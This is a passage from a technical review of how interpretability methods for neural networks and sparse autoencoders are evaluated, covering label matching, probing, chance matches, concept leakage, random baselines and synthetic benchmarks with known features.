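$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

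4. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 14,000, and they share 4,000. The union is 20,000 pixels, so the score is 0.20. This is well above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 60% of its region lies outside lamps and it misses 71% of the lamp area. Two regions of equal size would reach the cut-off by sharing only about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to establishing what one unit detects.

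The 0.5% threshold also gives units low scores on concepts that fill much of an image. If black covers 20% of the pixels and a unit's region covers 0.5%, all of it black, the score is 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, so the unit fails.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowdworkers 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and asked whether the label described most of them. They did this for units for which raters had already accepted a human description. The crowdworkers accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer of one network and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the human descriptions. Broden's colours and textures were apparently too limited to describe most of the early units.

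### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the network's activity do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because a network that first undoes it will classify every image exactly as before. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

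The BERT annotators, by contrast, found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. Their task was easier because any pattern in ten top sentences counted, whereas a unit in *Network Dissection* had to overlap with a labelled concept across a whole dataset. The type of layer may also matter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. AlexNet's fifth layer does this, but BERT's final output has no such step.

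The rotation result is good evidence that AlexNet's units align with human concepts more than they would by chance. It does not validate every match, because the rotated axes still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original units.

### Probing with one latent or a few

For text, labels usually apply to a word or a whole passage, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activity. A sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons or latents. With $k = 1$, it finds the neuron or latent that best predicts the label.

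*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven language models. Like *FADE*, it calculated precision and recall by treating each neuron as a detector of the label. A neuron with high precision and low recall for "French" may respond only to French nouns, while one with low precision and high recall may respond to something broader than French.

These numbers depend heavily on the unlabelled examples. If a dataset contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person will look like a politician neuron. If it contains only names, a neuron that responds to all political content may look like one instead. One neuron in the paper had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the other text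 to affect the score.

Matching a concept to several neurons introduces another ambiguity. Suppose no single neuron identifies living female footballers, but three together do. The model may have spread one concept over three neurons, or it may have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better probes than the model's raw activity. They ran 113 yes/no classification datasets through the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activity. They used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset and separate test data to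 measure its performance, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This prevents anyone from picking an SAE because it happened to do well on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help meaningfully when data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than plain logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

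An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, so weak baselines accounted for much of the apparent advantage.

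A latent's success at predicting a label is therefore no evidence that the SAE has found anything a simple probe would have missed. The latents could still be meaningful, because even a model's true features might improve probes only slightly, as Kantamneni and colleagues note.

In the same study, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the texts because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. Labels can also be used to correct a bad description. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific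 authors.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The punctuation latent shows that a feature can match a label because of something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) try to detect this by changing only the concept. They trained SAEs on the output of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs labelled for attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled for objects.

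The method first records whether each latent is on or off for each image and compares this with the labels by F1 score. Since a sparse autoencoder may divide one concept among several latents, it also matches small groups of latents to each label. To build a group, it picks the latent that fits the label best, sets aside the labelled images that latent covers, and looks for the latent that best fits the rest. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the F1 score or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three. A group counts as on if any of its latents is on. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did.

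A larger SAE offers more chances of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE:

$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

For the second test, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's breast might change from plain to spotted while its pose and background stay the same, or an umbrella might disappear from a street scene. A classifier and then people checked the edits. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change for the removed one, then

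$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the "spotted" group is active on 20% of the original pictures and 60% of the edited ones, while the "plain" group falls from 70% to 40%. The score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. For scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is zero.

The score was near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should be. Three established measures did worse on the same check, and one scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

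The best SAE size also differed between the two tests. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For street scenes and other everyday pictures, three of the four SAE designs eventually showed a similar pattern. Across all the SAEs, a better match tended to go with a better response to edits for birds, but not for scenes. A researcher who chose an SAE by its match alone could therefore end up with latents that respond less reliably to the concepts they are named after.

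The edited images are more convincing evidence than a correlation, but an image generator may introduce subtle changes that neither the classifier nor the people noticed. Klotz and colleagues partly address this by showing that latents matched to unedited attributes stayed stable. The edits also change only the picture, so testing whether the model uses a latent would require editing the latent itself.

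### Protein features and an expert database

In science, the labels may come from a database that experts maintain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids, and compared the latents with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. The concepts include binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are sections of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long.

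Calculating recall per amino acid would have penalised many precise latents. One latent fired on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else, so it had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere in it. This raised the latent's recall to 1.0. The adjustment is reasonable, but a latent can then score highly by identifying a domain without marking its full extent.

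Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 latents per layer with an F1 score above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on it, no latent matched a complex biological concept, though hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. The amino-acid matches are therefore weak evidence of what ESM-2 learned, whereas the matches with complex concepts depend on its training.

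Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One latent fired on a conserved position in a pattern called the Nudix box. It also fired strongly on a protein without a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif there. Under a strict count, this would have been a false positive.

### Chance matches among thousands of latents

Suppose a researcher tests 73,728 latents against one label, using a test that only 1% of unrelated latents pass. About 737 will pass by chance. If 20 latents track the label and all pass, only 20 of the 757 matches, or 2.6%, are real. Testing the same latents against 433 labels would produce about 319,000 chance matches.

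As with intruder tests, checking the matches again on new data removes most of the lucky ones. Only about seven of the 737 would pass twice. Simon and Zou similarly divided 50,000 proteins into two halves, chose the matches on one half and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on the other. Retesting also corrects the scores, because the best score among thousands is usually partly luck. However, closely related proteins may have ended up in both halves, which would make the second test less independent.

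Testing on new data reveals matches that arose by chance, but not flaws that both datasets share. For example, the latent that identified AI-written text by its punctuation would pass again on any sample from the same collection.

When there is too little data to split, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those they report. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each latent with an artificial counterpart. The study used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and a 32,768-latent SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-70M.

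Enkhbayar first kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. For each one, a program then generated a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but is created without using the sentiment labels. A logistic regression then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the latent's score is

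$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction should beat its knockoff as often as it loses, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all latents with scores of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

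$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, on average no more than about 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

The method's main assumption is that the researcher knows how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with estimated correlations, but SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, while its Gaussian knockoff would almost never be zero. The regression might therefore favour the latent or its knockoff for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the 10% guarantee may not hold. Enkhbayar states that the method does not assume normality, which is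 inconsistent with using Gaussian knockoffs.

Enkhbayar also concludes that 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. A latent can go unselected because there are too few data, or because another latent carries the same information. The method should produce some strongly negative scores by chance, so they are not a sign of misleading features, although the paper suggests they are. The experiment used one random seed, the paper reports only training accuracy (77.4%), and the initial selection excluded most rare latents. Even a valid selection would show only that a latent helps predict these labels, possibly through punctuation or some other accident of the dataset.

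### Concepts without a label

A feature can also fail to match because nobody labelled its concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. In *InterPLM*, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of the latents. The rest may include noise, but also patterns that biologists know and Swiss-Prot does not record, or that nobody has described yet. These unmatched latents may be the most interesting for discovery, but a score based on labels counts all of them as failures.

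A missing label can also produce a wrong name, because the procedure chooses the best available label. *Network Dissection* called one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". If the person was right, a richer set of labels might have prevented the mistake. Klotz and colleagues point out that poor annotations lead to poorly matched latents, which make the results of later image-editing tests unreliable.

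### What else a matched feature can carry

Even a feature that predicts its label perfectly may contain other information. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to make a final decision. For example, a model might predict "increased tremors" from sensor data and then use that prediction to diagnose Parkinson's disease. This design is supposed to let a doctor read the reasons for a diagnosis directly from the concepts.

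Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to decide from those two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

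The extra information came from the strength of the outputs. The network gave each concept a probability instead of a yes or no, and a digit that looked somewhat like a 4 got a higher value than one that looked nothing like it. These small differences preserved some information about the digit's shape, which helped distinguish odd digits from even ones. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in models that learn the concepts and the final task together, where training rewards the network for passing on anything useful. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs when the concepts are trained first, without using the task. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts but the model had outputs for only two. It still reached an AUROC of 0.999, whereas a network given the true values of those two concepts reached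 0.875. Adding a spare output for the missing concept did not stop the leakage, nor did removing correlations between the outputs. Reducing the outputs to yes or no does not fully solve the problem either, since even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is useful. The paper distinguishes two kinds, following earlier work that includes *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it, $C_j$ another concept and $Y$ the final label, then leakage occurs when

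$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \quad \text{or} \quad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the first case the representation reveals too much about another concept, and in the second too much about the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must get that information elsewhere, so blocking all leakage would make it less accurate. The paper also argues that people can still correct such a model's concepts and improve its answers, if it has been trained for these corrections. It responds to the concern that leakage reduces interpretability by arguing that an incomplete set of concepts cannot fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage.

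This is a good defence of leaky models as predictors, but a concept's name still doesn't fully describe what its output contains. SAE latents can have the same problem. Both Klotz and colleagues and Simon and Zou reduce activations to on or off before comparing them with labels, so a latent that switches on exactly when a bird has a spotted breast would get a perfect score even if its activation strength also depended on the bird's size. Later parts of the model could use both pieces of information.

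## Random baselines and synthetic data with known answers

A score from any of these checks is hard to interpret without knowing what score you would get if there were nothing to find. A random baseline provides that comparison by running the same analysis on a model or a set of features whose relevant parts are random. The random sentences in the BERT study and the untrained SAEs in the bird study were random baselines. A baseline's score must come from the data, the judge, the design of the test, or parts that are still trained.

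A method can also miss features that do exist. To test for this, researchers create synthetic data by mixing features they have chosen into artificial activity, then check whether the method recovers them, much as Armstrong did with his metal boxes.

### Randomising an image classifier

The best-known use of a random baseline in interpretability is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a lot when the learned weights are removed. Maps from some methods changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same while the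 upper layers were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

Later work questioned how much this test can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of task confounds the results, and used simple tasks to show that some of the conclusions may be artefacts of the task. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is useful.

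### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained SAEs on five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
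- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input);
- the model at "step 0", as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for each token, so that the same word has a different vector every time it occurs.

For each SAE, the team sampled 100 latents and used fuzzing to score the latents' descriptions. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The pattern also held in two models when the team trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

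The score was also poor at detecting bad SAEs. In the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with far fewer latents and only four active at a time reconstructed the activity much less accurately than standard SAEs, but had similar interpretability scores.

The features themselves looked different. In a fully randomised model, one latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description, people or entities with authority over something, sounded abstract, but the latent apparently detects a single token. In a model that kept its embeddings, another latent fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

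To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in randomised ones, which suggests that the trained models had learned features less tied to particular words.

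Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, because a latent that fires on arbitrary tokens also has high entropy. The control had high entropy throughout. Latents with both high entropy and a good description are more informative, and in the largest model these appeared only in the trained version. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary and recommend developing better measures of abstractness and routinely using random baselines.

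### Structure that survives random weights

There is a good explanation for coherent features in a network that has learned nothing. Text already has structure, and random weights can preserve it. Suppose that a sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ records which of many things are present in a passage, and that the model's input is a mixture of them, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$, the result is

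$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The list $\mathbf{z}$ is the same and only the directions that represent its entries have changed, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of these effects explains their main results.

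The control supports the explanation, since scores fell to near chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors. The "Stark" latent is coherent because the name is a real pattern in text, so its coherence is not evidence of what a model learned.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers considered the findings valid but partly a product of the automated scoring procedure. This account is second-hand, but the explanation is plausible because fuzzing is easy when the latent responds to one word. If it is right, the problem lies more in the scoring procedure than in the SAE, which strengthens the case against using that score alone.

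Trained models sometimes produce clearly different results from models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. When Simon and Zou shuffled a protein model's weights, its features still matched single amino acids but nothing else. The random baseline seems to do best on features already explicit in the input, so researchers should be most careful about claiming that a model learned those.

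### Randomising the SAE instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised either the SAE's encoder, which determines when latents fire, or its decoder, which holds their directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
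- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the usual tests. The baselines reached 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, an editing test that measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others. If these scores measure how well an SAE has learned meaningful features, full training should have won easily.

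These comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did this well on all of them. The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The last column is the editing score.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
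| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from a frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. With five latents instead of one, full training reached 0.85 on probing, compared with 0.80 for the best baseline and 0.72 for the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder, the only version in which the firing pattern is mostly random, produced far fewer interpretable latents, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

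### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight restriction, but it allows an angle of about 37 degrees. If $\mathbf{w}_0$ is a latent's starting direction, its final direction can be

$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}_0$. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{u}$. Since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature that training favours. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activity, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

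Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted region of any latent, meaning a cosine of 0.8 or more with the latent's starting direction, is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match but not the partial alignment just described, so "near random" is a misleading description of what the soft-frozen decoder can learn.

The table suggests that the remaining freedom matters for editing. The editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.68 as the minimum cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and to 0.56 when the directions are completely frozen. Probing shows no such trend, and a frozen decoder scores slightly higher on it than any of the soft-frozen ones. This supports the paper's criticism of single-latent probing as a test of whether the directions are meaningful.

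Probing and automated interpretability look only at when latents fire, so they never use the decoder. Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with two altered versions of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. In one, he shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents, and in the other he made all the weights random while keeping the average number of active latents about the same.

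| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder gives each latent another latent's direction, but it does not clearly lower two of the three scores. Those two scores measure the encoder, which is fully trained, so a frozen decoder is a weak test of them. When nothing is trained, all three scores fall clearly, though the probing score is still 0.744. Someone who expected a meaningless SAE to score 0.5 could easily mistake 0.744 for modest success.

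Together, the two papers provide good evidence that common scores can be high even when the directions are not meaningful, but much weaker evidence that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

### Choosing a random baseline

A good baseline removes the thing that the claim is about and keeps everything else. The choice therefore depends on the claim.

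| What the researcher randomises | What it suggests if the real features score no better |
|---|---|
| The studied model's weights | The features may come from the data and not from the model's training |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | Training that part adds little that the score can detect |
| The directions, as in the BERT and AlexNet studies | The chosen units are no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures |
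| The pairing of descriptions and features | The judge is not relying on the description |

An SAE can beat one of these baselines and fail another. For example, a latent that detects "Stark" may score far above the latents of a random SAE, yet the same latent could appear in an SAE trained on a random language model. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a concept therefore needs to compare it with a random language model, however well the SAE does against a random SAE.

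The random version should also match the real one in other respects. Heap and colleagues preserved the mean and variance of each weight matrix because the scale of the weights affects how activity grows from layer to layer. Their re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than did the step-0 model, whose weights differed in scale. Chanin matched the number of active latents because a random SAE in which nearly every latent fires on every token would fail for a reason unrelated to meaning.

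A baseline can also be too easy to beat. The noise control in the Pythia experiments removes even the identity of words, so almost any feature of real text will score higher. The control is useful for finding the lowest score to expect, but beating it by a large margin is little evidence of what training contributed.

### How large a margin is informative

A margin over the baseline has to exceed the noise in the measurement. To estimate this noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each need to differ by about

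$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. For automated interpretability this was 0.016, and for single-latent probing on five datasets it was 0.035. A version of the probing test with 113 datasets needed only 0.004.

These thresholds are too low for comparing training methods, because retraining an SAE can also change the score. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds per version. In single-latent probing, full training scored 0.721 (standard deviation 0.026) and the best frozen decoder scored 0.692 (standard deviation 0.014). The difference is 0.029, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.08. For editing, the interval for the difference between full training and the soft-frozen decoder runs from about −0.1 to 0.1.

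These results show only that three runs could not separate the baselines from full training, not that the two are equal. Across all the models and layers in the paper, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Some of the remaining comparisons may also involve real differences that so few runs could not detect.

Even a reliable margin can be small in practical terms. One way to express its size is as a share of the room that the baseline leaves:

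$$M = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

where $S$ is the score and $B$ is the baseline. For the interpretability scores in Chanin's experiment, this is $(0.790 - 0.694)/(1 - 0.694) \approx 0.31$. Using 0.5, the score for guessing, as the baseline would give 0.58, almost twice as much. The margin of 0.096 is about six times the threshold for noise, so this SAE's latents really do score better than random ones, but much less of the score is due to learning than the 0.79 suggests.

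The whole distribution of scores matters more than the average when a claim is about particular features. Suppose 60% of an SAE's latents pass a cut-off of 0.8, and 15% of the baseline's latents do. If artefacts pass equally often in both, they could account for up to 15/60, or a quarter, of the SAE's passing latents. A researcher who wants that share below 5% needs a stricter cut-off or another test.

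No single margin over the baselines is enough for every purpose. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines beside any new type of SAE, using several seeds, and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. A gap that is consistent across seeds and large relative to the distance between the baseline score and the best possible score is good evidence that training improved what the score measures. A small gap may mean that the features are no better than random ones or that the score can't detect the improvement.

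### Recovering 3,200 known features

Synthetic data can help to resolve this ambiguity because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 feature directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activity from them:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity from the start.

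They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activity that the SAE reproduces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2}$$

To measure recovery, they found the latent whose direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ was closest to each true feature and recorded the cosine similarity:

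$$\text{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

In the constant setting, every feature was active equally often. Three types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

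In the other setting, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems true of real models. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. But recovering only 7 to 9% of them is less bad than it sounds if the aim is to account for most of what happens in the model. The feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of features produces about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activations. For $q = 0.08$, this is 55%. If the 43% recovered by TopK were also the most common features, they would produce almost 99%. The missing features would still matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

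The data may also be harder than they look, because with 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.36, which makes the two easy to confuse. Nobody knows how crowded the features of a real language model are. TopK succeeded in the constant setting, so the task was possible, but its advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's good recovery was an artefact of the simplified setting. The other designs' failures could also be artefacts of that setting.

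### A larger and more realistic test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data with more of the properties that researchers expect in language models. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one feature under each parent can be active at a time.

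The SAEs in this test have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models are probably also too small to represent every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different true feature and measure how well their directions match. They also treat each latent as a detector of its closest feature and calculate its F1 score.

No design came close to perfect detection. The best, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. It trains its first latents to reconstruct the activity on their own, before the rest are added. Simple classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activity, but the classifiers had an easier task because they were trained with the correct labels.

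One design, Matching Pursuit, picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best explains what the earlier ones haven't. It had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. With real data, where only the reconstruction can be checked, the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

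Rankings on synthetic data can depend on details of training and measurement. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worst, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best among the five designs they tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but both groups tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and they disagree about how Matryoshka compares with those two. They used different settings and different measures of recovery, so neither ranking should settle which design to use.

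Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. It assumes that every feature is a single direction, the case SAEs are built for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable as long as the other settings are realistic, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features in a language model or how strongly those features overlap. Their best support is that several patterns known from real SAEs also appear in the synthetic data, including Matryoshka's combination of good features and poor reconstruction. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, because real features may not be single directions.

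### Testing the tests

Known features also let researchers check the scores they use on real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and compared their true quality with their results on synthetic versions of three common tests. He also included an ideal SAE that contained the first 4,096 true features and always activated them correctly.

Probing accuracy tracked the match with true directions fairly well when the task was to detect a single feature within the SAE's capacity, with a rank correlation of 0.70 using one latent and 0.76 using four. With 16 latents the test became too easy, and nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A small margin over a random baseline could arise in the same way, with scores near the ceiling while the features still differ in quality.

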